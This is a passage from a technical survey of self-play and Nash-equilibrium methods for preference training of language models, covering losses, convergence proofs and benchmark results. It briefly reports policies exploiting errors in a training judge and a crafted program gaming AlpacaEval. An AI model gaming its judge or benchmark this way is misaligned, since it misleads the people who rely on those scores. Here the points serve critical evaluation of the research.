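The exact gradient shows how a player would change its policy to raise its regularised payoff against a frozen copy of itself. If the model can represent every policy, this gradient is zero only at the regularised equilibrium.

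Online DPO doesn't have this property. Suppose there are only two responses, 70% of people prefer the first, the reference policy is uniform and τ = 1. Online DPO stops changing the policy when it gives the first response 70% of the time, while the regularised equilibrium gives it 55%. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that with two responses the methods agree only when people are evenly split.

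### Nash Prox: a slowly moving anchor

Tiapkin and colleagues show that the match also holds for individual samples. For each pair of responses, the Online IPO gradient is the same as that of REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient method, with each response serving as the baseline for the other, except for a constant factor and a limit on extreme values. Their result that simple self-play converges under a strong enough KL penalty therefore also applies to Online IPO.

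The proof needs this condition because exploitability measures the policy against its best opponent, which also changes after every update. The best reply to π is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ). If a response's win rate rises by one percentage point, its weight grows by 1% at τ = 1 but is multiplied by 2.7 at τ = 0.01. With a weak penalty, a small change in the policy can therefore produce a very different opponent. Sampling noise causes similar shifts, so the proof also requires batches that grow during training.

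Nash Prox adds a penalty for moving away from an anchor policy π_anchor, which slowly follows the policy in training. If τ_a is the strength of this penalty, the loss for a pair is

[m̃(winner) − m̃(loser) − 1/(2(τ + τ_a))]²,

where m̃(y) is the weighted average of ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] and ln[π(y)/π_anchor(y)], with weights in the ratio τ : τ_a. After each update, the anchor's parameters move a fraction κ of the way towards the policy's current parameters.

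In the main test, Tiapkin and colleagues set τ_a to 10τ, so the policy trained as if the penalty were eleven times as strong. When the policy stops changing, the anchor catches up with it and the extra penalty falls to zero, so the policy still settles at the regularised equilibrium for the original τ. Unlike COMAL and MPO, Nash Prox also keeps its fixed reference, which holds the policy near the original model.

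The convergence proof covers a version where the anchor stays fixed until the policy has nearly solved the current game. With τ_a = 10τ, each exact stage is guaranteed to cut the divergence from the equilibrium by about 5%. The moving average approximates this in practice, using a fraction κ = 1/(0.3t + 1) at update t, which is 25% at update 10 and 3% at update 100.

The test used artificial games in which a neural network received a random matrix as its prompt and chose from a fixed set of actions. The matrix determined the preferences, and in general no single set of scores could represent them. Over 25 runs, Nash Prox reached a lower average exploitability in the regularised game than Online IPO, Nash-MD, EGPO and online DPO, which diverged. Exploitability also rose at times during training for all four of the other methods.

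Tiapkin and colleagues treat these rises as direct evidence that the condition on the penalty is necessary. That goes further than their theory, which leaves open whether the condition is only an artefact of the proof. Noisy gradients and the network's limits could also cause such rises. Nash Prox also had two extra settings to tune, the anchor's strength and its speed.

The losses differ mainly in what they need from the judge and what a perfect fit would achieve:

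| Method | Input from the judge | Normaliser | Result of a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Win rates | Replaced by a constant | Approximately a Hedge step |
| DNO | Win rates | Cancels | Hedge step |
| REBEL | Rewards or win rates | Cancels | Hedge step |
| RSPO | Win rates | Replaced by a constant | Approximately a step in the game with the chosen penalty |
| INPO | One verdict per pair | Cancels | Mirror descent step in the regularised game |
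| Online IPO | One verdict per pair | Cancels | Regularised equilibrium |
| Nash Prox | One verdict per pair | Cancels | Regularised equilibrium |

### Win rates within a group as rewards

Developers can also keep SPO's original design and give the win rate as a reward to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in 2024, suits this well because it already samples several responses to each prompt. As *Range-GRPO* (2026) describes it, the algorithm gives response i the advantage

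(r_i − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

Every token in the response gets the same advantage. GRPO makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with a KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. It also clips the ratio between each token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range. Gao and colleagues object that clipping acts on individual samples and doesn't guarantee that the whole policy stays close to the old one.

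If r_i is response i's win rate within its group, the average reward is exactly ½ by antisymmetry. Subtracting ½ from r_i gives an estimate of the response's payoff against the current policy, without needing a critic or an estimate of the normaliser. In the example with four responses, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns the payoffs of +0.20, +0.05, −0.10 and −0.15 into advantages of 1.46, 0.37, −0.73 and −1.10. With the KL penalty, this is a form of self-play in the regularised game, and Online IPO is close to the same method with groups of two. The drawback is the number of comparisons, since a group of eight has 28 pairs and judging each pair in both orders takes 56 calls. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) combines GRPO with a pairwise preference reward for tasks without checkable answers.

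Dividing by the standard deviation can change the game, however. In a group of two, the win rates are equally far from ½, and the standard deviation equals that distance. If the judge reports probabilities, the advantages are therefore always +1 and −1, whether the majority is 51% or 90%. The policy then plays a version of the game that counts only which response the majority prefers, and each response in the running three-way cycle gets probability one third. If the judge gives single verdicts, the margins are preserved on average, because a response preferred by 90% gets +1 in only 90% of its comparisons. Larger groups reduce the distortion, and omitting the division removes it.

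*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) makes a related objection for ordinary reward scores. Normalising them within a group can bias training towards the majority's preferences when users' preferences differ.

### How DNO in practice became iterated DPO

*Direct Nash Optimization* proves that the average policy approaches the equilibrium when each update is exact, and it bounds the error of learning an update from samples. Its experiments use a different procedure. Each round has five steps:

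1. Sample five responses to each prompt from the current policy and add one from GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model that serves as a teacher.
2. Have GPT-4 Turbo score all six on a six-point scale.
3. Keep pairs in which the better response scores at least 5 and the other scores at least two points lower. A one-point gap is enough if the better response came from the policy itself.
4. Mix in some pairs from earlier rounds, up to 30% from the previous round and 15% from the one before.
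5. Train with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference.

Each response gets a single score, so the data for one prompt can't contain a preference cycle, although cycles were a main reason for using the game. The policy also competes against the teacher's answers, not only its own.

The loss has changed too. Payoffs can differ by at most 1, so DNO's target never exceeds σ(1), or 73%, while DPO's target for the preferred response is always 100%. *Direct Nash Optimization* justifies using DPO's target by multiplying all payoffs and 1/η by the same constant, which leaves the exact update unchanged but moves DNO's targets towards 0 or 100%. With a constant of 10, the target for responses 1 and 4 rises from 59% to 97%, while the target for responses 1 and 2, whose payoffs differ by only 0.15, rises to 82%. Selecting pairs with large payoff differences therefore makes 100% a better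 approximation without a very large constant, which would increase the amount of data needed.

A target of 97% fixes a finite gap between the two log-ratios, but a target of 100% has no finite solution, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. In the toy cycle that Liu and colleagues used to test COMAL, repeated DPO moved away from the equilibrium.

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the practical procedure and concluded that the theoretical guarantees do not apply to it. They also note that the bound on sampling error is useful only if the training data cover the relevant responses well, which nothing ensures for a neural network.

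One guarantee for exact updates might seem to justify stopping early. The updated policy maximises P(π ≻ π_t) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t), and keeping π_t would score exactly ½. It follows that

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ ½ + (1/η) · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t),

so each new policy beats the one before it. In a cycle, though, policies can keep beating their predecessors while they circle the equilibrium. A win over the previous round is good evidence of progress only if the preferences are close to a single ranking.

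The number of rounds is also far too small for the theory to give a useful guarantee. SPPO, INPO and the main DNO experiments all used three rounds. Even with only three possible responses and exact updates, the Hedge bound after three rounds guarantees a preference rate of just 7% against the strongest opponent. That bound applies to the average of the policies, but DNO returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data and INPO returns the last one.

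## What experiments on language models show

Convergence theorems guarantee almost nothing after three rounds of training, so the evidence for self-play on language models comes from benchmarks. The most common is AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. The model under test answers each instruction, and a second language model, the judge, compares the answer with one from a fixed opponent. By default, GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and opponent. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins, so GPT-4 Turbo scores 50%.

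Judges of this kind tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled win rate. A regression estimates how much differences in length contributed to the judge's verdicts and predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. With the default judge and opponent, the resulting ranking of models closely matches that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots (rank correlation 0.98). AlpacaEval figures below are length-controlled unless marked as raw.

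According to Tsai and colleagues, a raw win rate measured on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.9 percentage points. Two models tested independently therefore have to differ by about five points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This margin accounts only for the choice of test instructions, and repeating the training could also change the score.

### An early test of different opponents

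Munos and colleagues trained small T5 models to summarise online posts and varied the opponent. The opponent was a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, where a weight of 0 on the reference gives pure self-play and a weight of 1 gives a fixed opponent. The judge during training was a preference model with three billion parameters, fitted to 92,820 human comparisons. At its best, it agreed with human raters on about 78% of test comparisons, against 76% for a reward model of the same size.

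PaLM 2 Large, a much larger model, evaluated the trained models by comparing summaries from each pair. Each resulting figure is based on 2,000 samples and has a margin of error of at most 2.3 points.

| Weight on the reference | Preferred to self-play (PaLM 2) | Preferred to RLHF (PaLM 2) | Score against RLHF (training judge, with KL penalties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 50.0% | 48.9% | 74.1% |
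| 0.125 | 59.2% | 59.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.25 | 50.4% | 51.9% | 75.2% |
| 0.375 | 54.5% | 56.1% | 74.4% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 50.1% | 66.1% |
| 0.625 | 45.1% | 43.6% | 45.0% |
| 0.75 | 31.0% | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 21.1% | 14.8% | 16.7% |

Weights from 0.125 to 0.375 did better than either extreme. The model trained with a weight of 0.125 beat all 13 other models in the experiment, which makes it a Condorcet winner among the 14. But the advantage over self-play nearly disappears at 0.25 and returns at 0.375, which suggests that some of these differences come from variation between training runs.

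Training against a fixed opponent, the reference policy, produced the weakest model, even at beating that opponent. PaLM 2 preferred this model to the reference policy 94% of the time, compared with 98% for the self-play model. Munos and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the judge used in training. However, overfitting should have raised its win rate under that judge, where it also beat the reference policy less often than the self-play model did (93% versus 98%). Another possible explanation is that a policy learns little from an opponent it almost always beats.

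Self-play scored 74% on the training judge's measure, but PaLM 2 rated self-play and RLHF nearly level. Part of self-play's lead probably reflects quirks of the training judge, since self-play had trained with that judge and RLHF with a separate reward model. The score also includes KL penalties, which may account for some of the lead.

Munos and colleagues say they are not claiming that their approach beats RLHF. The result of that comparison depends on the quality of two learned models, and they used the same settings for all the game-based methods instead of tuning each one. They add that the shared settings may explain why their results differ from those in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, which tuned every method separately.

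### Scores over successive rounds

Since 2024, several groups have applied self-play to chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. The largest run in *Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO) lasted six rounds and reached 33% on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo provided the teacher's answers and judged responses during training. INPO started from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model and reached 42.6%, with an openly available preference model as the judge during training.

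The next table gives results round by round. In the first three rows, PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, provides the training preferences, and GPT-4 Turbo is both the evaluation judge and the opponent. In the last two rows, GPT-4o fills all three roles, so those scores aren't comparable with the first three.

| Method and base model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length before and after (characters) |
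|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated DPO, Mistral 7B v0.2 | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 1,676 → 2,189 |
| SPPO, Mistral 7B v0.2 | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 1,676 → 2,163 |
| RSPO, Mistral 7B v0.2 | 17.1% | 23.2% | 27.9% | 35.4% | 1,676 → 2,286 |
| DNO re-implementation, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% | 2,237 → 3,786 |
| DNO re-implementation, Mistral 7B v0.1 | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 1,375 → 7,506 |

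Repeated DPO is a useful control for SPPO because both used the same base model, prompts and judge. SPPO finished six points ahead. But it led by only two points over another three-round DPO model with the same base and judge, released by the company Snorkel, which scored 26.4%. So the implementation of the baseline matters as much as the choice of method.

Scores may not keep rising with more rounds of training. Tang and colleagues reproduced SPPO and extended it to nine rounds. The score peaked at 29.2% in the third round, and performance declined in later rounds. They suspect that the policy began exploiting errors in PairRM. A reverse KL penalty reduced the decline, which fits the theoretical reason for staying near the reference policy.

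RSPO, Tang and colleagues' version with a penalty, beat SPPO on all three base models, by 6.9 points with Mistral 7B, 4.9 with Llama 3 8B and 1.3 with Gemma 2 2B. The last lead is too small to mean much. They chose the type and strength of the penalty separately for each base model, partly to get a high AlpacaEval score, so the reported gains are probably somewhat overstated. RSPO with PairRM as the judge did about as well on Llama 3 8B as SPPO with a judge of eight billion parameters, so a penalty may partly make up for a weak judge.

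The penalty also kept answers more varied. Tang and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured the overlap in their wording with self-BLEU, which is lower for more varied answers. After three rounds, the score was 0.758 for SPPO and 0.691 with a reverse KL penalty. Greater variety doesn't show that a policy is closer to an equilibrium mixture, since the variety may come from the original model.

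A model's AlpacaEval score can also rise while its other abilities get worse. In the original SPPO experiments, three rounds of DPO lowered Mistral's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 41.9% to 32.3%, while its AlpacaEval score rose by five points. SPPO left the mathematics score almost unchanged at 42.7%.

### The 2026 re-implementation of DNO

In 2026, Tsai and colleagues published what they believe is the first independent re-implementation of DNO's practical procedure. They ran the experiments in the second half of 2024. Each round used a third of the roughly 64,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o as both teacher and training judge.

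Both base models improved in every round when GPT-4o was the opponent. Against the older June 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama rose from 49.6% to 70.2%, while Mistral rose from 18.4% to 38.7% after two rounds and then stopped improving. The trained Llama model also outscored the untrained Llama 3.1 70B against GPT-4o, by 45.3% to 41.4%.

We can infer little about the algorithm from that last result. Tsai and colleagues point out that SimPO, which trains on stored comparisons without any game, brought Llama 3 8B to 44.7% on the public leaderboard, where Llama 3 70B scored 34.4%.

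Models can also improve without GPT-4o as the training judge. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the smaller Llama model reached 40.1%, a gain 62% as large as the original. With Mistral Large, the Mistral model reached 16.3%, a gain 82% as large. The Mistral model made all of its improvement in the first round, so the steady rise seen in the main runs doesn't always occur.

Tsai and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure. These experiments used a separate training configuration for Llama 3.1 8B, again with GPT-4o as both judge and opponent:

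| Variant | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always counts as better | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's answer wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |
| One policy answer per prompt instead of five | 44.9% | 39.7% | 3,251 |

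The first and last rows are the hardest to reconcile with a self-play interpretation, because they suggest that comparisons with the teacher, GPT-4o, contributed more than comparisons between the policy's own responses. With only one policy answer per prompt, every pair contains that answer and GPT-4o's, so the policy never competes with itself. This version still scored as well as the full procedure. Removing the teacher's answers leaves only comparisons between the policy's own responses, as the game requires, but the score fell by seven points, level with the 37.0% that ordinary DPO reached on stored comparisons.

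Removing the teacher's answers or the earlier pairs barely changed the raw win rate, so almost all of the apparent damage comes from the length adjustment. The adjustment is meant to reduce the advantage of long answers, but it raised the score of the run with the longest answers and sharply lowered the scores of two runs whose answers were half as long. Tsai and colleagues had not checked whether the method remains valid for answers of this length. The variant without earlier pairs also started from a different checkpoint, although it still scored 9.9 points below a matched run that kept them.

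Other settings mattered less than expected. Scores stayed between 43.9% and 46.0% whether the policy gave one, three, five or seven answers per prompt. In another set of runs, Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum rating difference needed to form a training pair. Raising it from one point to five cut the pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but scores stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%.

Each of these figures comes from one training run. Three sets of experiments used the standard settings of five answers and a two-point difference, with scores of 45.3%, 43.9% and 37.7%. The training scripts differed and the last run had a step limit, so the spread doesn't reflect random variation alone. Still, the gap of almost eight points under the same nominal settings is about as large as the effect of removing a component.

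### Does the game help beyond online training?

All these methods use judgments of fresh answers from the current policy, and that alone could explain much of the improvement. In a 2025 comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues, cited by Tsai and colleagues, training that refreshed its samples only every few updates did about as well as fully online training, and both did much better than training on a fixed dataset. A fair test of the game therefore requires comparing these methods with one that also learns from fresh comparisons but isn't designed to find the equilibrium, such as online DPO.

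Tiapkin and colleagues compared it with two methods that aim for the regularised equilibrium, Online IPO and Nash Prox. They started from the same fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B model and used a pairwise judge based on Gemma 2 2B for training. The larger Gemma 3 27B then compared the results on new prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons in which it preferred the row's model, with 99.9% intervals of 1.7 points either way for the comparisons among the three trained models:

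| | Starting model | Online IPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Online IPO** | 93.6% | – | 47.2% |
| **Online DPO** | 93.3% | 52.8% | – |
| **Nash Prox** | 94.3% | 56.3% | 53.4% |

Nash Prox performed best, but Online DPO beat Online IPO. If aiming for the equilibrium were what mattered, Online IPO should have beaten Online DPO. Nash Prox differs from Online IPO mainly in its slowly moving anchor, which stabilises training, so the anchor is the more likely source of the gain. The comparison didn't include Online DPO with the same anchor, which would have shown whether the equilibrium objective adds anything.

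The three head-to-head results also fit a model with a single score per policy almost exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 53.4% preference for Nash Prox over Online DPO and a 52.8% preference for Online DPO over Online IPO imply a 56.2% preference for Nash Prox over Online IPO, and the measured figure is 56.3%. If these policies are typical, a single score describes each policy well, and preferences between policies have little cyclic structure that self-play training could exploit.

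Tiapkin and colleagues left out two other game-based methods, Nash-MD and EGPO, because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 hours of GPU time. Nash-MD is slow because it has to sample from a mixture of two models, and that mixture seemed to help in the summarisation experiment. No one has therefore tested whether that early result holds against Online DPO in this setting.

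Comparisons between game-based methods can't settle the question either. Chen and colleagues report 47.5% for Llama 3 8B trained with S-SPPO. This method softens the judge's verdicts on similar answers and pushes the model's internal representations of the two answers apart. But their version without softened verdicts scored 44.8%, six points above the 38.8% that SPPO originally reached with a Llama 3 model of the same size. That gap is larger than the improvement they attribute to their own changes.

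The DNO experiments lack a different control, a baseline trained to imitate GPT-4o's answers. A 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which Tsai and colleagues cite, found that much of the apparent benefit of training with AI feedback arose because the model supplying feedback was stronger than the one that had written the examples for earlier fine-tuning. In that analysis, imitating GPT-4's answers directly worked better than the feedback methods tested. The imitation baseline in the DNO re-implementation learned from UltraFeedback's older answers, many of them from models weaker than Llama 3.1 8B. Training it on GPT-4o's answers instead might have closed some of the gap.

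### Problems with judges, length and baselines

In the DNO re-implementation, GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, scored the candidates, supplied the opponent's answers and judged the final contest. A model trained this way may learn to sound like GPT-4o, and GPT-4o may then score it higher for the resemblance, an effect called preference leakage. Tsai and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2026), who measured an average leakage score of about 24% when the same model generates the training data and judges the results, and about 3% to 9% when the generator and judge are different models from the same family. These figures come from other experiments and can't be subtracted from the DNO results, but they make it hard to attribute the full 13.6-point gain to better quality.

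Using Llama 3.1 70B as the training judge solves only part of the problem, because GPT-4o remained the final judge and Tsai and colleagues had no record of which model wrote the teacher's answers in that run. The five-point drop from the GPT-4o version could come from less accurate training verdicts, less imitation of GPT-4o, or both. The Gemma experiments have a milder form of the problem, since the policy and both judges are related. But all the methods shared those judges, so any bias should affect their ranking less than their absolute scores.

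Ratings during training cannot replace an independent test. By the third round, GPT-4o rated the Llama model's answers 0.26 points higher than its own on a six-point scale. But in the final benchmark against GPT-4o, the model won 388 comparisons, lost 416 and tied one, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. GPT-4o's average rating of its own answers also fell from 4.86 to 4.26 over the three rounds. The prompts changed between rounds and may have become harder, or GPT-4o may have rated its answers relative to the others it was shown.

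Long answers remain a concern even after length control. Mistral's average answer became more than five times as long during the DNO runs. About 5% of the final Llama answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit, and some were cut off. Comparing answers of similar length would be more direct, but Tsai and colleagues did not do this.

AlpacaEval is also easy to fool on purpose. Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a program that ignores the instruction and always returns the same crafted text, and it achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. There is no sign that ordinary self-play leads models to this trick. But since a program can score that high without giving a useful answer, a score in the 40s isn't enough by itself to show that a model's answers are good.

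Some baselines are too weak to support any ranking. In the DNO study, SPPO and online DPO scored 31.3% and 29.9%, both below the 31.7% the model scored before this training. Tsai and colleagues tried only two learning rates for these methods and draw no conclusion about either. Switching between the two rates changed win rates by five to ten points, enough to reverse most of the comparisons in this field. If they used AlpacaEval to select the better rate, the reported scores are also slightly too high, a possibility they acknowledge.

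### What remains unmeasured

None of these language-model experiments estimates exploitability, the quantity that self-play training should reduce in theory. Tiapkin and colleagues measured it only in artificial games with a fixed set of actions. A win rate against GPT-4 Turbo can't replace it, because exploitability depends on how a model performs against its strongest possible opponent.

The summarisation study comes closest to measuring exploitability, with its contest among 14 models. No other model won more than 47% of its comparisons with the best one, so none exposed a weakness. But none of them had been trained to beat that model. A stronger test would freeze the finished model and train a new one against it. The new model's win rate would give a lower bound on exploitability, since a better-trained opponent might win more often.

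The experiments also don't show cyclic preferences among people, which were the original reason for using the game. The colour experiment with Gemma 2 2B used an artificial population, and Tsai and colleagues state that they didn't test how DNO handles cycles. The summarisation results contain loops among the trained models. For example, in PaLM 2's comparisons, self-play narrowly beats the model trained with a weight of 0.5, which beats RLHF, which beats self-play. But the preference rates in these loops are all within about one point of 50%, well inside the margin of error. A language model made the final comparisons in all these studies, so none of them measures whether people prefer the results.

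Training small chat models on judgments of newly generated answers makes language-model judges more likely to prefer the models' answers. This happened with several base models, losses and training judges, including judges outside the GPT family, and an independent team reproduced it for DNO. Keeping the policy near a reference or a slowly moving anchor also has reasonable support, since Tang and colleagues and Tiapkin and colleagues both found benefits with different losses and evaluation judges. The experiments do not establish that solving the game works better than well-tuned online DPO. They also do not test models beyond about eight billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about current frontier systems.

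## Extensions to dialogue, images and several players, and games that drop the symmetry

So far, each player in the preference game has submitted a single text. The argument for training one learner applies to anything a judge can compare in pairs, as long as both players have the same options and swapping their submissions flips the sign of the payoff. Researchers have used this to extend self-play to whole conversations, images and models whose weights they can't change. Other methods add players, change the payoffs or let one player move first, and some of these need more than one policy.

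### Comparing whole conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) has the judge compare only finished conversations, because a good reply can look worse when judged on its own. For example, a support chatbot that asks for more details seems less helpful than one that answers at once, until the user's reply lets it solve the right problem.

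In this game, each player chooses a policy for an entire conversation. Both start from the same prompt, and each talks to its own copy of a user whose replies it doesn't control. The judge picks the better conversation. Swapping the players leaves the game unchanged, so one policy can train against itself. Lang and colleagues call the method multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO).

A preference between whole conversations doesn't show which replies were responsible for it. MTPO assigns credit to earlier turns with a Q-function, a standard tool of reinforcement learning. Let x be the conversation so far and y the next reply. Leaving out the KL penalties, Q(x, y) is the average rate at which the finished conversation is preferred to opposing conversations if the policy replies with y and then continues as usual. The opposing conversations start from the opening prompt instead of from x,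 so a good reply has to lead to conversations that also beat those that took a different course from the start.

Suppose the chatbot asks for details half the time and answers at once the other half. Conversations that open with the question beat the policy's own conversations 60% of the time, and the others do so 40% of the time. The opening question then gets a Q-value of 0.6, although the benefit appeared several turns later. The update at each point in the conversation is

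π_{t+1}(y | x) proportional to π_mix(y | x) · exp(η · Q(x, y)),

where π_mix is the geometric mixture of the current and reference policies. With η = 1 and no pull towards the reference, the probability of asking rises from 50% to 55%.

Adjusting each turn separately is enough because the difference between two policies' overall preference rates is the sum of the gains at individual turns. Lang and colleagues use this to prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game. For conversations of H turns, the divergence after T rounds is at most 32 · H · B²/(τ²(T + 1)), where B bounds the size of the Q-values, including penalties. If τ is 0.1, conversations have ten turns and some replies have a probability of e^(−100) under the reference policy, the proof allows B to be 400. The bound is then about five billion divided by T, which is too large to be useful for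 real training runs.

In practice, a second network uses the conversation so far to predict how often the finished conversation will be preferred. If the prediction rises from 45% before a reply to 60% after it, training makes that reply more likely.

The main test used a simulated teacher who had to explain a topic to a simulated student with a preferred way of learning. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, supplied the preferences and the final verdicts in this comparison:

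| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on whole conversations preferred to RLHF on single turns | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO preferred to RLHF on whole conversations | 71% | 86% |

This version of MTPO used the mixture from Nash-MD as its opponent. It beat plain self-play in 56% of comparisons scored by a smaller judge model. Lang and colleagues suspect that a nearly deterministic policy learns little from comparing two almost identical conversations, and that the mixture adds variety.

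Nash-MD, which aims for an equilibrium, won only 37% of its comparisons with RLHF when both were trained on judgments of single turns. Lang and colleagues think these judgments were inaccurate, and that RLHF suffered less because it stayed closer to the reference policy.

MTPO was also tested on a simulated car dealer, where the sale price provides a true reward. Training directly on the price gave an average reward of 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 using only comparisons. When MTPO and RLHF both used models fitted to stored preference data, MTPO reached 58.6 and RLHF 53.2. A single score explains every preference in this task, so MTPO's advantage can't come from handling cyclic preferences.

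### Image generators

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it gradually over many steps. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which each player submits an image for the same text prompt and the judge picks one. The payoff depends only on the finished images, so the players are interchangeable and the model can compete with its own previous version.

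The losses for language models require the probability of each response, but the probability of an image is a sum over every sequence of noisy images that could have led to it. Hu and colleagues apply the mirror descent update to these sequences and give each one the preference rate of its final image. They then use an approximation from an earlier version of DPO for images, in which they add noise to the winning and losing images and measure how accurately the model predicts that noise. Training improves the prediction for the winner relative to the loser, with both measured against the original model and the previous round's model.

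The method, Diff.-NPO, starts from the same update as INPO but replaces INPO's squared error with DPO's logistic loss, which changes where training ends up. Once the policy stops changing, it is identical to the previous round's model, and the loss reduces to that of online DPO with a weaker penalty. As the earlier example with two responses showed, online DPO generally doesn't settle at the regularised equilibrium. The game therefore motivates the update, but even a perfect fit wouldn't solve the game unless the weight on the original model were zero.

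Hu and colleagues trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between images. They report better results than existing preference-based methods on several measures.

### Solving a small game for each prompt

Developers who can only query a model can't retrain it, but they can choose among its answers. The usual method, best-of-N, samples N responses and returns the one with the highest reward score. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, replace the score with a game, in a method called Best-of-Nash:

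1. Sample N responses to the prompt.
2. Have a preference model judge every pair, and fill in the reverse of each pair as one minus the result.
3. Find the equilibrium of the resulting N × N game by linear programming.
4. Draw the final answer from the equilibrium mixture.

Both players choose among the same N responses, so the game is symmetric and has a shared solution. With 64 responses, there are 2,016 pairs to judge. Each pair is judged in only one order, and the reverse entry is filled in with the opposite sign. This makes the table antisymmetric, but any position bias stays in the payoffs. A second method, Nash mirror descent, replaces linear programming with self-play on the N probabilities. It counts the latest payoffs twice, as Optimistic Hedge does, and returns the average policy.

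The theoretical guarantee for Best-of-Nash depends on ε, the root-mean-square error of the preference model on pairs from the reference policy, and on p_min, the smallest probability that this policy gives to any response. If the number of samples N is at least 4 · ln(2/ε)/p_min, the exploitability of Best-of-Nash is at most 1.5 · ε/p_min. With 20 equally likely responses and an error of one percentage point, this requires 424 samples and guarantees a preference rate of only 20% against the strongest opponent. For a language model, p_min is too small for the bound to guarantee anything.

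The weakness comes more from the problem than from the algorithm. A judge with a small average error can still be badly wrong about a rare response, and an opponent can choose that response. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method relying on the same judge can improve on their bound by more than a constant factor.

In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 64 samples per prompt, another language model compared the answers with reference answers from each dataset. Draws count as half a win:

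| Method | TLDR (summaries) | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash mirror descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

On TLDR, Best-of-Nash performed nearly as well as a version of the model trained with DPO. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so the gain on TLDR is uncertain, but the other two gains are too large to be due to chance. Comparing 64 samples with one also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the equilibrium and how much from having more answers to choose from. Neither method can find a good answer that the model almost never produces.

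### More than two players

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO), Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that a single opponent gives too narrow a view of people's preferences. In their game, each of n players chooses a policy to maximise its average preference rate against the others, minus a KL penalty. If all players face the same judge, swapping any two leaves the game unchanged.

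However, Cai and Zheng (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that the ordinary equilibrium policy is also an equilibrium of the game with extra players. If everyone else uses it, a player's average preference rate equals its preference rate against that one policy, which can't exceed one half. Any benefit of adding players therefore has to come from the training process.

In practice, the opponents in MNPO are earlier versions of the same policy. Each update starts from a weighted geometric mixture of several past policies, which should make training smoother. After three rounds with Gemma 2 9B, and with GPT-5-mini as the judge, MNPO scored 57.3% on AlpacaEval against 56.1% for INPO, a gap too small to mean much. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, MNPO scored 52.3% and INPO 48.0%. The training preferences came from a reward model that gives each response a single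 score, so they contained no cycles, and the results don't show how well MNPO handles them.

Wu and colleagues also tried giving each player its own reward model as judge. The players are then no longer interchangeable, because swapping them changes which model judges each one. One player's gain also need not equal the others' loss. The convergence guarantee no longer applies, and training needs a separate policy for each reward model. The three policies scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval, but all were slightly below the shared-judge version on Arena-Hard.

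Cai and Zheng change the payoff so that extra players do matter. They consider a model that offers k answers and lets the user pick one. In their game, k + 1 players each submit one answer, and a player's payoff is the chance that a random user likes its answer best. A short argument gives the guarantee:

1. The players are interchangeable, so if they all use the same policy, each wins with probability 1/(k + 1).
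2. At equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another answer.
3. Any rival answer therefore beats k samples from the equilibrium policy at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

The k samples together win at least k/(k + 1) of the time, which is 50% for one sample, 67% for two and 90% for nine. Cai and Zheng prove that no method can guarantee more in general.

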